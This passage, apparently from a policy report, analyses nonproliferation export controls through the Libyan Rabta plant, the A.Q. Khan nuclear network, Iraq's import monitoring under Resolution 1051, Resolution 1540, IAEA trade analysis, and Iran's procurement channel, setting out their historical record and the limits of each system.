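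Lists and licences also did little about what happened after delivery. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, writes that suppliers of dual-use goods have few ways to check whether buyers misuse them. The paper also notes that the nuclear group adopted its dual-use controls when confidence in inspections was low, before the Additional Protocol strengthened the IAEA's powers, and that those powers still do not cover dual-use exports.

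Rabta survived its exposure. In March 1990 American military intelligence estimated that the plant had made 30 tonnes of mustard gas, while German intelligence reported that makeshift methods were corroding its equipment. Libya announced a fire there the same month, but satellite photographs suggested that the plant was largely intact. Libya then sought suppliers outside the Australia Group. An Indian company supplied equipment for Rabta, and Indian engineers were building there in 1994, according to the Mail & Guardian. DW's *German Sentenced Over Libyan Weapons Deal* (2008) reports that German courts jailed two businessmen in 1997 for another sale of chemical weapons equipment to Libya, and in 2008 gave a suspended sentence to a third, who had fled to Lebanon. When Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas.

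## The A.Q. Khan network

Libya was looking for nuclear technology while it planned Rabta. In January 1984 its officials met Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant, and he offered to sell them centrifuges. They declined because they thought the technology was beyond Libya's industry, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a history of the Libyan programme. Khan, who had spent the previous decade buying for Pakistan, became a seller over the next two decades, and Libya returned as his biggest customer.

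### Buying for Pakistan

Khan worked in the Dutch enrichment industry until 1975, the year after India's nuclear test. He returned to Pakistan with stolen centrifuge designs and a list of about 100 companies that supplied parts and materials, according to the Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?*. Pakistan's factories could not make most of the parts, so the list was as useful to him as the designs.

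Middlemen placed the orders, mostly with European firms, and routed shipments and payments through the United Arab Emirates. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman and lifelong friend of Khan, claimed to have worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies (Mian 2007, *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*). Khan later boasted that Western firms had begged him to buy. Many of the sales were legal because the goods were not on any control list.

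The suppliers were ordinary engineers and traders, and Perkovich (2006) concludes in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* that greed was their main motive. Some also made a political argument. Peter Griffin, a British supplier, said he had told customs investigators that the world was safer if everybody had "a big stick" than if only a few countries did.

The purchases worked. Khan claimed that his plant at Kahuta was making weapon-grade uranium by 1982, and a former deputy director of the CIA dated Pakistan's first bomb to 1987. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of attempted espionage in 1983, but an appeal court threw out the verdict two years later because he had never properly received the summons.

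### From buyer to seller

By the late 1980s Khan had a supply chain, a tested design and a stock of surplus centrifuges, as Pakistan was moving to a better model. His scientists published papers on building and testing centrifuges, and his laboratory handed out sales brochures at arms fairs.

Iran was the first major customer. In 1987 it bought centrifuge designs and sample machines. Iran told the IAEA that it had turned down other items on offer, which related to making weapon components. A larger sale followed in 1994 or 1995, when B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met Khan while selling air conditioning to his laboratory, shipped two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. According to Tahir's account in the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), the buyers paid about $3 million in cash.

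Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* estimates that Iran bought about 500 centrifuges in the mid-1990s. In a year, these could have made only about a quarter of the weapon-grade uranium needed for a bomb. The drawings and samples were more useful to Iran than the centrifuges because they let its engineers skip years of research. Iran had drawings of Pakistan's newer model by 1996.

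According to an Iraqi intelligence memo dated 6 October 1990, a middleman claiming to speak for Khan also offered Iraq a bomb design, help with enrichment, and purchases from Western Europe through a company in Dubai. Iraq had invaded Kuwait two months earlier and was under a UN embargo. Its nuclear officials suspected a trap because Pakistan was an American ally, and they advised asking for a sample. They later told inspectors that they never received one, and war broke out in January. Egypt and Syria reportedly declined similar offers.

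Least is known about the network's dealings with North Korea. Pakistan had been buying North Korean missiles for cash. It ran short of foreign currency in about 1996, and the two countries are believed to have then agreed to swap missiles for centrifuges. American intelligence knew of at least 13 visits by Khan to North Korea. For years North Korea denied having an enrichment programme, but in November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges.

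Whether Khan was acting for Pakistan is still disputed. On television in 2004 he took sole responsibility, but journalists at an official briefing that month reported that he had told investigators that one former army chief approved the help to Iran and two supported the North Korean deal. The London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) concluded in the dossier Mian reviews that he was both an official and a private businessman, "in varying degrees according to the circumstances". In either case, no licensing office stopped him. Pakistan belonged to neither the NPT nor any supplier group, and until UN Resolution 1540 in 2004 it had no explicit international commitment to control its exports.

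### The Libyan order

After refusing Khan in 1984, Libya dealt with him again between 1989 and 1991. It bought information on the older type of centrifuge, and its officials decided they had overpaid. They renewed contact in 1995 and in 1997 received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more.

Libya concealed its earlier dealings with Khan even after it had given up the programme. According to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, Libya first told the IAEA that its work with Khan began in 1995. It corrected this in 2007 and 2008, after members of the network had given the agency a different account.

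After receiving two sample centrifuges of the newer type in September 2000, Libya ordered 5,000 more and then raised the number to 10,000, with the pipes, pumps and electrical equipment to run them. It also ordered a workshop to make parts itself. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, estimate that 10,000 such centrifuges could have produced about 250 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for at least ten bombs.

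Each centrifuge has about 100 different parts, so the order came to about a million parts. The network had the parts made outside Pakistan and divided the work so that few suppliers could see its purpose.

| Country | Part in the Libyan order | In the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2003? |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Designs and sample machines | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Transshipment through Dubai | No |
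| Malaysia | Stationary aluminium parts, about 15% of the total | No |
| Singapore | Aluminium for the Malaysian factory | No |
| South Africa | Equipment to feed in and draw off uranium gas; a failed attempt at rotors | Yes |
| Turkey | Motors and power supplies | Yes |
| Switzerland | Engineers and purchasing agents | Yes |
| Spain and Italy | Most of the equipment for Libya's workshop | Yes |

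The Malaysian factory belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering, known as SCOPE, and had about 30 permanent staff. Tahir offered it a contract worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million), supposedly for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, supervised the work. SCOPE sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The police concluded that its managers did not know what they were making. Malaysia's nuclear regulator later looked at photographs of the parts and said they could have fitted many kinds of industrial machine.

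Libya received large numbers of parts for the newer model but none of the rotors, the fast-spinning tubes in which a centrifuge separates uranium. Tradefin, a South African engineering firm, had tried to make them and failed. So in December 2003 Libya had many casings and pumps but, apart from the samples, no complete centrifuge of the type it had ordered. Albright and Hinderstein thought in 2005 that Libya could have finished the plant in four or five years if the network had survived. Their forecast assumes that someone would have managed to make the rotors, and the network had not found anyone who could.

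In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also gave Libya documents for a nuclear warhead, apparently of a Chinese design from the 1960s. The IAEA found no sign that Libya had worked on the design, and judged that Libya could not have made the components.

### What suppliers saw

The IAEA traced the Libyan equipment to companies and other entities in 13 countries. Eight of those countries belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2003: Germany, Italy, Japan, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland and Turkey.

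Membership in a supplier group sometimes made smuggling easier. Albright and Hinderstein write that a company in South Africa or Turkey could buy from other members "essentially without checks" on the end use, because exporters assumed that the government there was enforcing the same rules. Both governments were failing to do so. Turkey's failures dated back to the late 1970s and 1980s, when the United States sent it dozens of protests about electrical parts going to Pakistan. Turkey replied that its laws gave it no power to interfere. It later passed a stronger law but hardly enforced it.

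Other sales involved goods that the control lists did not cover. Some of the equipment for Libya's workshop fell below the specifications on the dual-use list but was good enough for the job. The aluminium SCOPE bought was not controlled either.

Malaysia's police argued that the country had broken no commitment, since the NPT does not mention centrifuge parts and Malaysian law did not control them. Blackford answers that no member of the Zangger Committee could plausibly deny that the treaty's phrase "especially designed or prepared" covers such parts. But Malaysia was not a member, so the police had an arguable case. They were wrong, however, to claim that an Additional Protocol would not have required Malaysia to report the exports, because the protocol's export list covers centrifuge parts.

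### What inspectors saw

Libya had been under full-scope safeguards since July 1980. Its declared programme consisted of a research reactor and a small test assembly at Tajura, near Tripoli. Inspectors found the declared material in order but missed undeclared work at the same site. Between 1984 and 1990 Libya irradiated several dozen small uranium samples in the reactor without telling the IAEA, and separated a tiny amount of plutonium from some of them in the laboratory next door. Jon Wolfsthal of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, found it "especially disturbing" that Libya had used inspected facilities undetected, according to the Business Recorder's *Libya secretly made bomb grade plutonium* (2004).

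Almost nothing about the centrifuge programme appeared in the accounts. Libya should have reported its pilot enrichment plant and the roughly two tonnes of uranium gas it imported in 2000 and 2001, but it reported neither.

Iran also had full-scope safeguards and no Additional Protocol. It broke its safeguards agreement by secretly testing centrifuges with uranium. But it could lawfully start building a large enrichment plant at Natanz without announcing it, because it did not accept the IAEA's 1992 request for early notice until 2003. An exile group revealed the site in August 2002. When inspectors first saw the centrifuges in February 2003, they recognised a modified Dutch design.

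An Additional Protocol would have given inspectors more to check in both countries. But even with one in force, South Africa did not report the enrichment equipment that Tradefin made for Libya, because the government was not monitoring its factories closely enough.

The IAEA's one good lead was a memo recording Khan's offer, which its inspectors found in 1995 at a farm belonging to Hussein Kamel, the Iraqi defector. When the agency asked Pakistan about it, the government and Khan denied everything. Because Pakistan was outside the NPT, the IAEA had no right to inspect Khan's laboratory. The question was still open when inspectors left Iraq in December 1998.

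### What intelligence services saw

American intelligence had been tracking Khan since the late 1970s, and his role was public by 1979, when the *Washington Post* named him as the engineer who had left the Netherlands with lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints. The US National Security Agency routinely intercepted faxes and telexes from German and Swiss firms, looking for orders connected to Pakistan's programme.

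The United States had the information but put other aims first. It cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 over the enrichment programme. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote that security policy toward Pakistan could not be "dictated by our nonproliferation policy". The United States needed Pakistan to pass weapons to the Afghan resistance. Under President Reagan, it gave Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid and waived the nuclear sanctions for six years. It stopped the aid again only in 1990, after Soviet troops had left.

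By the late 1990s intelligence agencies also had signs that Khan was helping Iran and North Korea. When American officials raised the matter, Pakistan denied it, and the Americans were unwilling or unable to show enough evidence to change its position. Revealing the evidence might have exposed its source, but waiting also did harm, because the sales to Libya took place while the agencies were watching.

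### The seizure and Khan's arrest

In early 2003 the British and American governments decided to act. That autumn a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, left Dubai for Libya, and the two countries' intelligence agencies arranged with Germany and Italy to divert it. Italian authorities searched it at Taranto on 4 October and removed five containers.

The police inventory of the containers lists 25,442 aluminium parts of nine kinds, about 2.5 per cent of the million parts that Libya's order required. The 2,208 casings would have been enough for about a fifth of the centrifuges ordered.

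According to testimony in the House Committee on International Relations' *The A.Q. Khan Network* (2006), the search missed Turkish-assembled centrifuge motors on the same ship. They went on to Libya, which later handed them over. Tahir told the Malaysian police that he had sent another consignment of Turkish electrical equipment two weeks after the seizure and that it had also arrived.

Libya announced on 19 December that it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The seizure made denial much harder, but how much it contributed to the decision is uncertain. Libya had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since March 2003 and wanted an end to sanctions, and American troops had recently overthrown the government of Iraq. Libya then let inspectors see its equipment, weapon documents and payment records, so investigators know far more about its purchases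 than about Iran's or North Korea's.

The Libyan evidence made it hard for Pakistan to avoid acting against Khan. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, recalled telling President Musharraf in early 2004 that Washington was about to make the matter public. Khan was soon in custody, and on 4 February he confessed on television. Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest, which a Pakistani court ended in 2009. Pakistan gave Khan written questions from the IAEA but never let outsiders interview him. He died in 2021.

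### Who deserves credit for the seizure

In May 2003, five months before the search at Taranto, President Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments cooperate to stop shipments of weapons and related goods. American officials presented the *BBC China* seizure as the initiative's first great success. John Bolton, the under secretary of state responsible for the initiative, said it had played a major and perhaps decisive part in Libya's decision.

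John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the operation, contradicted this in 2005. He told Boese, in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, that the operation was "separate" and came out of earlier efforts to track Khan. A foreign official who knew the operation agreed and called it only "in the spirit of" the initiative. Condoleezza Rice, by then secretary of state, retreated to saying that the initiative had provided a "framework for action". But the Arms Control Association reported that her department's Robert Joseph again cited the ship as an example in July 2006.

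Wolf's account is more convincing. The initiative gave governments no new legal powers, and Germany had stopped suspect cargoes in transit without it. A tip from an informant is also a simpler explanation of how the agencies knew which ship to stop. As Kerr (2006) noted, the journalist Ron Suskind reported that the CIA had recruited Urs Tinner, the engineer at the Malaysian factory, and that he told it about the shipment. The initiative may have made it easier to get quick help from Germany and Italy, both of which had joined. But the effect cannot have been large, since the network was already known and the tip came from inside it.

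### The prosecutions

Few members of the network served long sentences. Mark Fitzpatrick, who edited the IISS dossier, told Congress in June 2007 that about 40 people had been publicly named as Khan's associates and only a handful were in prison. He said the network had broken no law in some of the countries involved (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *A.Q. Khan's Nuclear Wal-Mart*, 2007).

Pakistan prosecuted no one and released the last of its dozen or so detainees in May 2006. Malaysia cleared SCOPE, which later closed, and held Tahir without trial until 2008. The Taipei Times (2008) reported that the Malaysian official discussing the case did not say whether the investigation had found Tahir innocent.

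South Africa had more success with prosecutions because Johan Meyer, the head of Tradefin, admitted knowing that the equipment was for an enrichment plant and testified against others. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer, and his Swiss colleague Daniel Geiges pleaded guilty and received suspended sentences. Geiges had told an interviewer that he was three years from retirement and feared losing his job if he went to the authorities. He also argued that the plant could have made only enough uranium for one bomb a year, and that Libya would therefore have needed two centuries to catch up with Israel.

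In Germany, the first trial of Gotthard Lerch, an engineer accused of arranging the South African work, collapsed in 2006. In 2008 a second court sentenced him to five and a half years, much of which he had already spent in custody.

The Swiss case shows how intelligence work can get in the way of a prosecution. Swiss prosecutors wanted to try Urs Tinner with his brother Marco and their father Friedrich, and in 2005 they began asking the United States for documents and access to the seized equipment. David Albright told Congress that more than a year later they had not received an acknowledgement, although Libya had let them interview witnesses in Tripoli. If the CIA had recruited Urs Tinner, it had a motive for keeping the case out of court. The Swiss government destroyed many of the files in 2007, saying that the weapon designs among them were too dangerous to keep. In 2012 a court convicted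 all three men under a plea agreement, and none had to return to prison.

Suppliers had little to fear from such light penalties. Fitzpatrick told the 2007 hearing that investigators were confident that none of the named associates was still in the business, but he was less sure about those who had escaped notice. The buyers were still active. Albright quoted a European company official who had seen no change in the pace of Pakistan's illicit orders after Khan's arrest, and Fitzpatrick judged that Iran's purchasing organisation was at least as large as Khan's network had been.

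### Two readings

Many observers took the network as proof that supplier controls had failed. Pakistan bought what it needed for a bomb from countries that opposed its getting one. Private traders then came close to delivering an entire enrichment plant to Libya, using workshops in states that had promised to prevent such sales. Khan's customers also obtained the designs, which export controls cannot recover. The IAEA found that much of the network's information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form, which makes it easy to copy.

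Blackford suggests an opposite reading, that Iran and Libya might never have needed Khan if the established nuclear suppliers had been willing to export complete enrichment or reprocessing plants, which they have not done since the 1970s. The IISS dossier likewise finds that tighter controls on sales between governments pushed the trade toward private firms. Iran did try to buy openly. In January 1995 Russia agreed in principle to sell it a centrifuge plant, but dropped the idea that spring when President Clinton objected. At about the same time, Iran was paying cash for Pakistan's discarded equipment. American pressure did more to stop the Russian sale than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, since Iran met the group's safeguards condition.

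The controls could also stop individual orders. In 2003 Germany used a catch-all control to block a sale of aluminium tubing to North Korea. The tubing fell just short of the specification on the dual-use list, but officials concluded that North Korea would use it for centrifuge casings. The control worked as intended, in a country with good intelligence and a capable licensing office.

Supplier refusals were only part of the reason buyers went to Khan. Blackford also thinks that Iran and Libya did so largely to keep their enrichment plants away from inspectors. A plant bought openly from a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would have come with safeguards, so a buyer who wanted secrecy would have needed a black market even if every supplier had been willing to sell. Inspections therefore deserve some of the credit that the second reading gives to export controls.

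That reading also depends on the black market having been a difficult place to buy. Prices were fairly low. George Tenet, a former CIA director, thought that $100 million could make a buyer a nuclear power, which is a modest sum for an oil exporter. Delays and poor quality were bigger problems. Libya paid for information it considered overpriced and for South African pipes that never arrived, and one of its two sample machines was unfit for use with uranium gas. A smuggler's customer cannot sue over such failures. Still, Libya's own weakness explains part of the delay. A foreign expert worked there for about a decade, until 1992, without producing a working centrifuge, and Libya itself turned Khan away in 1984.

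The second reading fits Libya well and Iran poorly, because the two customers differed in what they could make themselves. Libya depended on finished parts from abroad, so each shipment was a chance to stop its programme, and the failure to find a rotor maker held up everything else. Iran used the drawings and samples to learn to build centrifuges at home, and by 2003 its programme could survive the loss of its supplier. Even in Libya's case, refusing to sell complete plants only lengthened the supply chain, which gave intelligence services more people to recruit and more ships to search. This brought no benefit until governments used those openings, more than twenty years after they first learned what Khan was doing.

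## Systems that joined export controls to declarations

Nobody could see the whole of the Khan network's trade. Customs officers in Turkey could see motors leave for Dubai, and inspectors near Tripoli knew what Libya had declared, but no office was responsible for comparing shipments with declarations. Chemical inspectors do compare exporters' and importers' reports, usually long after the goods have moved, and nuclear inspectors can ask an importer to confirm an export reported under the Additional Protocol. The UN Security Council has twice gone further, for Iraq in 1996 and for Iran from 2016, by requiring both the buyer's and the seller's governments to document a sale before the goods left. Between those two orders, the Council required every state to control its exports, and the IAEA began collecting information from companies.

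### Iraq after the Gulf War

After the 1991 war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to accept monitoring for as long as the Council chose. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Because Iraq had bought much of its weapons programme abroad, the Council also asked for a way to track its future imports, which took more than four years to agree. *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman of the Security Council* (Eitel, 1995) forwarded the plan on behalf of the committee overseeing the embargo on Iraq. In March 1996, the Council made the plan binding on every state through Resolution 1051, *Security Council Resolution on approval of the mechanism for monitoring Iraqi imports* (UN Security Council, 1996).

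If an Iraqi vaccine plant wanted to import a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes that can also serve a biological weapons programme, Iraq had to file a form with the inspectors' centre in Baghdad before it shipped. The form named the supplier, the item, the user and the expected dispatch date. The centre sent it to a joint UNSCOM and IAEA unit in New York, which gave the sale a number. Iraq passed the number to the supplier, whose government filed its own form with New York. Once the fermenter arrived, inspectors could tag it, check that the named user had it, and return without notice to see whether it was still there.

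The shared number dealt with the problem of buyer and seller describing the same goods differently, which still often makes chemical trade reports hard to compare. It also helped that both governments reported a sale while they were still arranging it, when mistakes were easy to correct.

Iraq had to report everything the monitoring plans covered, including goods they described only in general terms. Suppliers' governments had to report only the items the plans named specifically, because the drafters wanted to keep the paperwork manageable for them. If inspectors found a reportable item that Iraq had not reported, they were to presume that Iraq had bought it for a forbidden purpose, and the item would normally have to be destroyed or removed.

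If Iraq was importing more of a dual-use item than its civil industry could need, inspectors could also tell it to stop, and then advise all states against new contracts for that item. Another rule covered cargo rerouted on the way, as shipments to the Khan network's customers were at Dubai. A transit country that learned a cargo was now going to Iraq had to tell the joint unit, though this only helped if the country found out.

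Resolution 1051 left governments free to decide whether to sell. It was designed for the period after the embargo, when Iraq would trade normally again. In the UN Security Council's debate, one delegate argued that Iraq would benefit because other states and companies would be more willing to trade with it. While the embargo lasted, anyone wanting to sell Iraq a listed item still needed permission from the sanctions committee.

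That period never came. The Council lifted the embargo on civil goods only in May 2003, after the American-led invasion, so nobody tested the system on ordinary trade. Inspections had broken down years earlier. UNSCOM (1996) had called the import system the final building block of its monitoring, but in October 1997 Iraq announced conditions on inspections that UNSCOM (1998) described as unacceptable. The inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. In the meantime the joint unit could receive forms, but there were no inspectors in Iraq to check deliveries.

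### What investigators found after 2003

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, found no stockpiles of banned weapons. It concluded that Iraq's capability to make them had been "essentially destroyed in 1991", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. officials say report ignored plans to monitor Iraqi weapons*. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild the capability once sanctions ended, though it found no formal written plan.

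Iraq had kept buying military and dual-use goods under the embargo. The Iraq Survey Group found that it gained eight new procurement partners between 1998 and 2003. Companies from Russia, North Korea, Poland, India, Belarus, Taiwan and Egypt sold it goods, and Yemen helped pass shipments on. The Group's chapter *Regime Finance and Procurement* opens with Saddam's remark in January 2000 that the embargo would not end by a vote but would "corrode by itself". Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors when they returned, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had illegally imported 380 rocket engines, some of them in the previous month. The engines suited a missile that turned out to exceed the permitted range, and the inspectors had begun destroying those missiles when the war started.

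It is hard to say how much Resolution 1051 contributed to the absence of weapons in Iraq. Most of the weapons were destroyed five years before the Council adopted it. The system may have discouraged Iraq from starting again, but so did the embargo, the inspections and repeated American and British bombing. The Iraq Survey Group's list of suspicious purchases does not resolve this, because the group did not know which of them the UN had approved and so could not tell which broke the sanctions.

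Critics of the group's report said it ignored the UN's monitoring. A Yale scholar of the inspections argued that the monitoring would have continued after the embargo was lifted, so Iraq would not have been free to rebuild. This was legally correct, but Iraq had shut the inspectors out while still under sanctions, and there is little reason to think it would have cooperated more once it had nothing left to gain. The Council formally ended the monitoring in June 2007.

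The design was strong because a defeated state had to accept inspectors anywhere in its territory and the joint unit had only one country's imports to follow. These conditions were unusual, and Eitel's plan noted that no other import or export control system came with such inspection rights.

### Resolution 1540

Unlike the Iraqi system, which monitored one buyer, Resolution 1540 covered every possible seller. The Security Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's televised confession. Like Resolution 1051, it rests on the part of the UN Charter that lets the Council bind all members, including those that would never have joined a supplier group. Some governments objected at the time that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for the rest.

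The resolution is aimed at "non-State actors", meaning people or companies that act without a state's lawful authority, such as terrorists and private traffickers. States may not help them obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them, and must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-State actors to obtain them. States must also account for sensitive materials, guard them, police their borders and control exports. Export controls must cover transit, transshipment, re-export, and the financing and transport of a sale, and must include checks on the end user. Such laws, if enforced in 2003, would have covered both the Malaysian factory that made Khan's centrifuge parts and the Dubai companies that shipped them on.

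But the resolution has no common control list. It calls on states to draw up their own where necessary, so two neighbours can both comply while controlling different goods. It also doesn't require states to report individual sales. A committee of the Council collects information on each state's laws, which its experts enter in a standard matrix, but it receives no shipping records to compare.

The committee's figures are therefore a better measure of reporting than of enforcement. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Security Council* (2025) reported that 185 of the UN's 193 members had filed at least one report. A report may describe measures a state only plans to take, so a government with a draft law counts the same as one with a working licensing office. By November 2025, 39 states had submitted voluntary action plans.

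Figures on actual laws are lower. Only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had passed national export-control laws by March 2026, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Malaysia, one of the six, passed its law in 2010.

Having a law can also do little to stop illicit procurement, as Tradefin's work for Libya in South Africa showed. Officials at a forum in Manila in March 2026 similarly said that lists and licensing procedures are no longer an adequate measure, and that how early a government spots a risky order and how well companies check their own sales matter as much.

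The committee cannot inspect anyone or punish a state for weak controls. It offers help, and its experts visited four states by invitation in the year to November 2025. It also matches requests for assistance with offers, but it received only five new requests in 2025, although 46 states and 20 organisations had standing offers. In about September 2025 it approved its first technical guide to export controls, more than 21 years after the resolution.

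Its experts have begun talking to shipping companies, which hold records that many governments lack. In March 2026 they met DHL, which said it checks shipments, customers and vendors against UN, American and European sanctions lists. These checks can stop a known trafficker, but a newly formed front company will not be on any list.

Divisions in the Council have hurt the committee's staffing. When the committee's annual briefing fell due in March 2026, the Council had not yet agreed who would chair its committees that year, so the United States gave the briefing as Council president that month. Members also complained about unfilled expert posts. The committee's mandate runs until 30 November 2032, according to the United Nations' *9204th Meeting (AM)* (2022). It is preparing a full review, planned for 2027, of how states have carried out the resolution.

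### The IAEA's trade analysis

The IAEA investigated the Khan network through its invoices and shipping papers. After 2004, the agency kept a small team of analysts in its safeguards department to study nuclear trade. The team uses public trade data and information that governments volunteer. It has also asked governments to let their companies report suspicious enquiries, including orders they turned down.

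Refused orders are valuable because declarations don't include them. If a pump maker in one country and a valve maker in another each turn away a small order from the same trading firm, neither has much reason for alarm. An analyst who sees both orders may recognise equipment for an enrichment plant, and can then check whether the state concerned has declared one. Company reports also include enquiries that never reached a licensing office, unlike the refusal notices that supplier governments exchange.

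The arrangement is voluntary at every stage. A company may not want to admit who has approached it, and a government may not want its firms talking to an international body. The agency also has weaker powers when a lead concerns only dual-use goods. Blackford quotes the agency's November 2004 report on Iran, in which it warned that its authority to investigate possible weapons work was limited without some link to nuclear material. Its analysts may therefore spot a worrying purchase of machine tools while its inspectors have no right to see where the tools went.

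Blackford proposed closing part of this gap by amending the Additional Protocol so that suppliers would have to report certain dual-use exports, and recommended a treaty on nuclear export controls for the longer term. Governments have adopted neither proposal. Most precision machine tools go to ordinary factories, so reporting every sale would be a heavy burden. Blackford's amendment would have covered only some transfers.

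Outsiders can't judge how many hidden programmes the trade analysts have helped to find, because the agency keeps the information confidential. Some years after Khan's exposure, Albright, Brannan and Stricker found in *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan* that governments still had limited ability to detect the trade. They thought too many of the major successes had come from military attacks, seizures at sea or in port, and specialised intelligence work. They wanted governments to rely more on early detection and on companies that watch their own sales.

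### The Iran procurement channel

The 2015 agreement between Iran and the major powers, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran would still need to import goods for its permitted nuclear work and civil industry, so Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, created a single lawful route for these purchases. Every state needed the Council's advance approval to sell Iran most goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists, or any other item that the state thought could contribute to forbidden work. This made the lists, which are voluntary guidelines within the group, binding on all states for sales to Iran.

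An exporter first applied to its own government, which sent a proposal to the Council. The proposal had to describe the item, identify the exporter and importer, and give the end use and its location, according to *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) by the Joint Commission's Procurement Working Group. Iran had to provide an end-use certificate, signed by its atomic energy organisation for nuclear purchases and by its industry ministry for the rest. The exporting government had to obtain the right to check the goods in Iran. The IAEA received a copy of any proposal with a nuclear purpose.

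| Stage | Who decided | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Working group of the parties to the agreement, by consensus | 20 working days, extendable to 30 |
| Appeal against a refusal, if two members asked within five working days | Joint Commission of the same parties, by consensus | 10 working days |
| Final decision | UN Security Council | 5 working days |

The working group consisted of China, France, Germany, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union as coordinator. Because it approved sales by consensus, the United States could block a Chinese or Russian sale, much as it could block its allies' sales under COCOM. Iran had a seat even though it was the buyer, which none of the supplier groups would have allowed. An approved exporter received a letter with a reference number to show to customs. Some goods for light-water reactors, the most common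 type of power reactor, required only a notice to the Council.

The procurement channel received few proposals at first. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* reports six in the first year and 16 by mid-June 2017. The total had reached 44 by December 2019, according to Pecsteen de Buytswerve, the diplomat who oversaw the resolution for the Security Council (*Letter dated 16 December 2019 from the Security Council Facilitator*, 2019). The Council had approved 30 and refused five, and the proposing states had withdrawn nine.

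Five years later the total had reached only 52 proposals (Frazier, 2024, *Letter dated 16 December 2024 from the Security Council Facilitator*). Of these, 37 had been approved and ten withdrawn, while refusals still stood at five. Five states submitted all the proposals. A decision took 50 calendar days on average, which is about what the rules allow when the working group uses its extension and nobody appeals.

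About six proposals a year is very few for a country with Iran's industry. Iran may have needed little, exporters may have found the process too slow or feared the publicity, and some buyers may have gone around the channel. The figures are consistent with all of these explanations, but with so few proposals, the reviewers always had time to examine each sale. While Iran kept to the agreement, inspectors had unusually wide access to its nuclear sites, so an item bought outside the channel would have been evidence of cheating wherever they found it.

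The United States left the agreement in May 2018. The channel stayed open, but the United States no longer took part in the working group. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)* noted that Washington would have to rely on other members to reject a dangerous sale, while renewed American sanctions exposed much of the lawful trade to penalties. An exporter could therefore lose its American business even if the Council had approved the sale.

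The rules also stopped keeping up with technology. In November 2019 a Council member blocked a proposal to adopt the newest versions of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, and Frazier's 2024 report still referred to the old ones. By then Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol and had removed monitoring equipment. The IAEA said it had "lost continuity of knowledge" about how many centrifuges Iran was making. Reviewers could still examine a proposed import, but inspectors could no longer compare it with a reliable account of what Iran had.

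By May 2025 the working group had met 99 times and had no proposals to review, according to Sekeris (2025), in *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council*. That August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom accused Iran of breaking the agreement and started the procedure for restoring UN sanctions. Sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not block their return with a veto. The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records that on 19 September only four members voted for such a resolution, with nine against and two abstaining. A second attempt also failed, and the UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as back in force from 27 September.

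Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, so the return of sanctions closed the channel only three weeks early. Iran maintains that the resolution simply ended on that date, according to Iran International's *Iran says UN Resolution 2231 has formally ended* (2025). Russia and China also deny that the sanctions returned. The channel is closed either way, but what replaced it depends on whether the sanctions are in force. If they are, states must again refuse Iran most sensitive nuclear goods; otherwise, each exporting government again relies on its own law and the supplier groups' guidelines.

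The dispute has also disabled the Council's sanctions committee on Iran, which should be providing oversight. The committee exists again on paper, but Russia and China reject its authority. In June 2026 the Council had to vote on whether to discuss the subject, and agreed to by 11 to 2 with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The American delegate complained that two members were blocking the committee's regular report. Liberia proposed that the Secretariat report to the Council in the meantime.

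## Which approach stopped more: the evidence compared

The UN Security Council made buyers and sellers report the same sale only for Iraq and Iran. Elsewhere, supplier groups and universal declaration regimes covered many of the same countries at the same time, so most results have several possible causes. Results in Iran are also hard to attribute, because its enrichment programme faced refused orders, inspections, sanctions and sabotage within about two decades.

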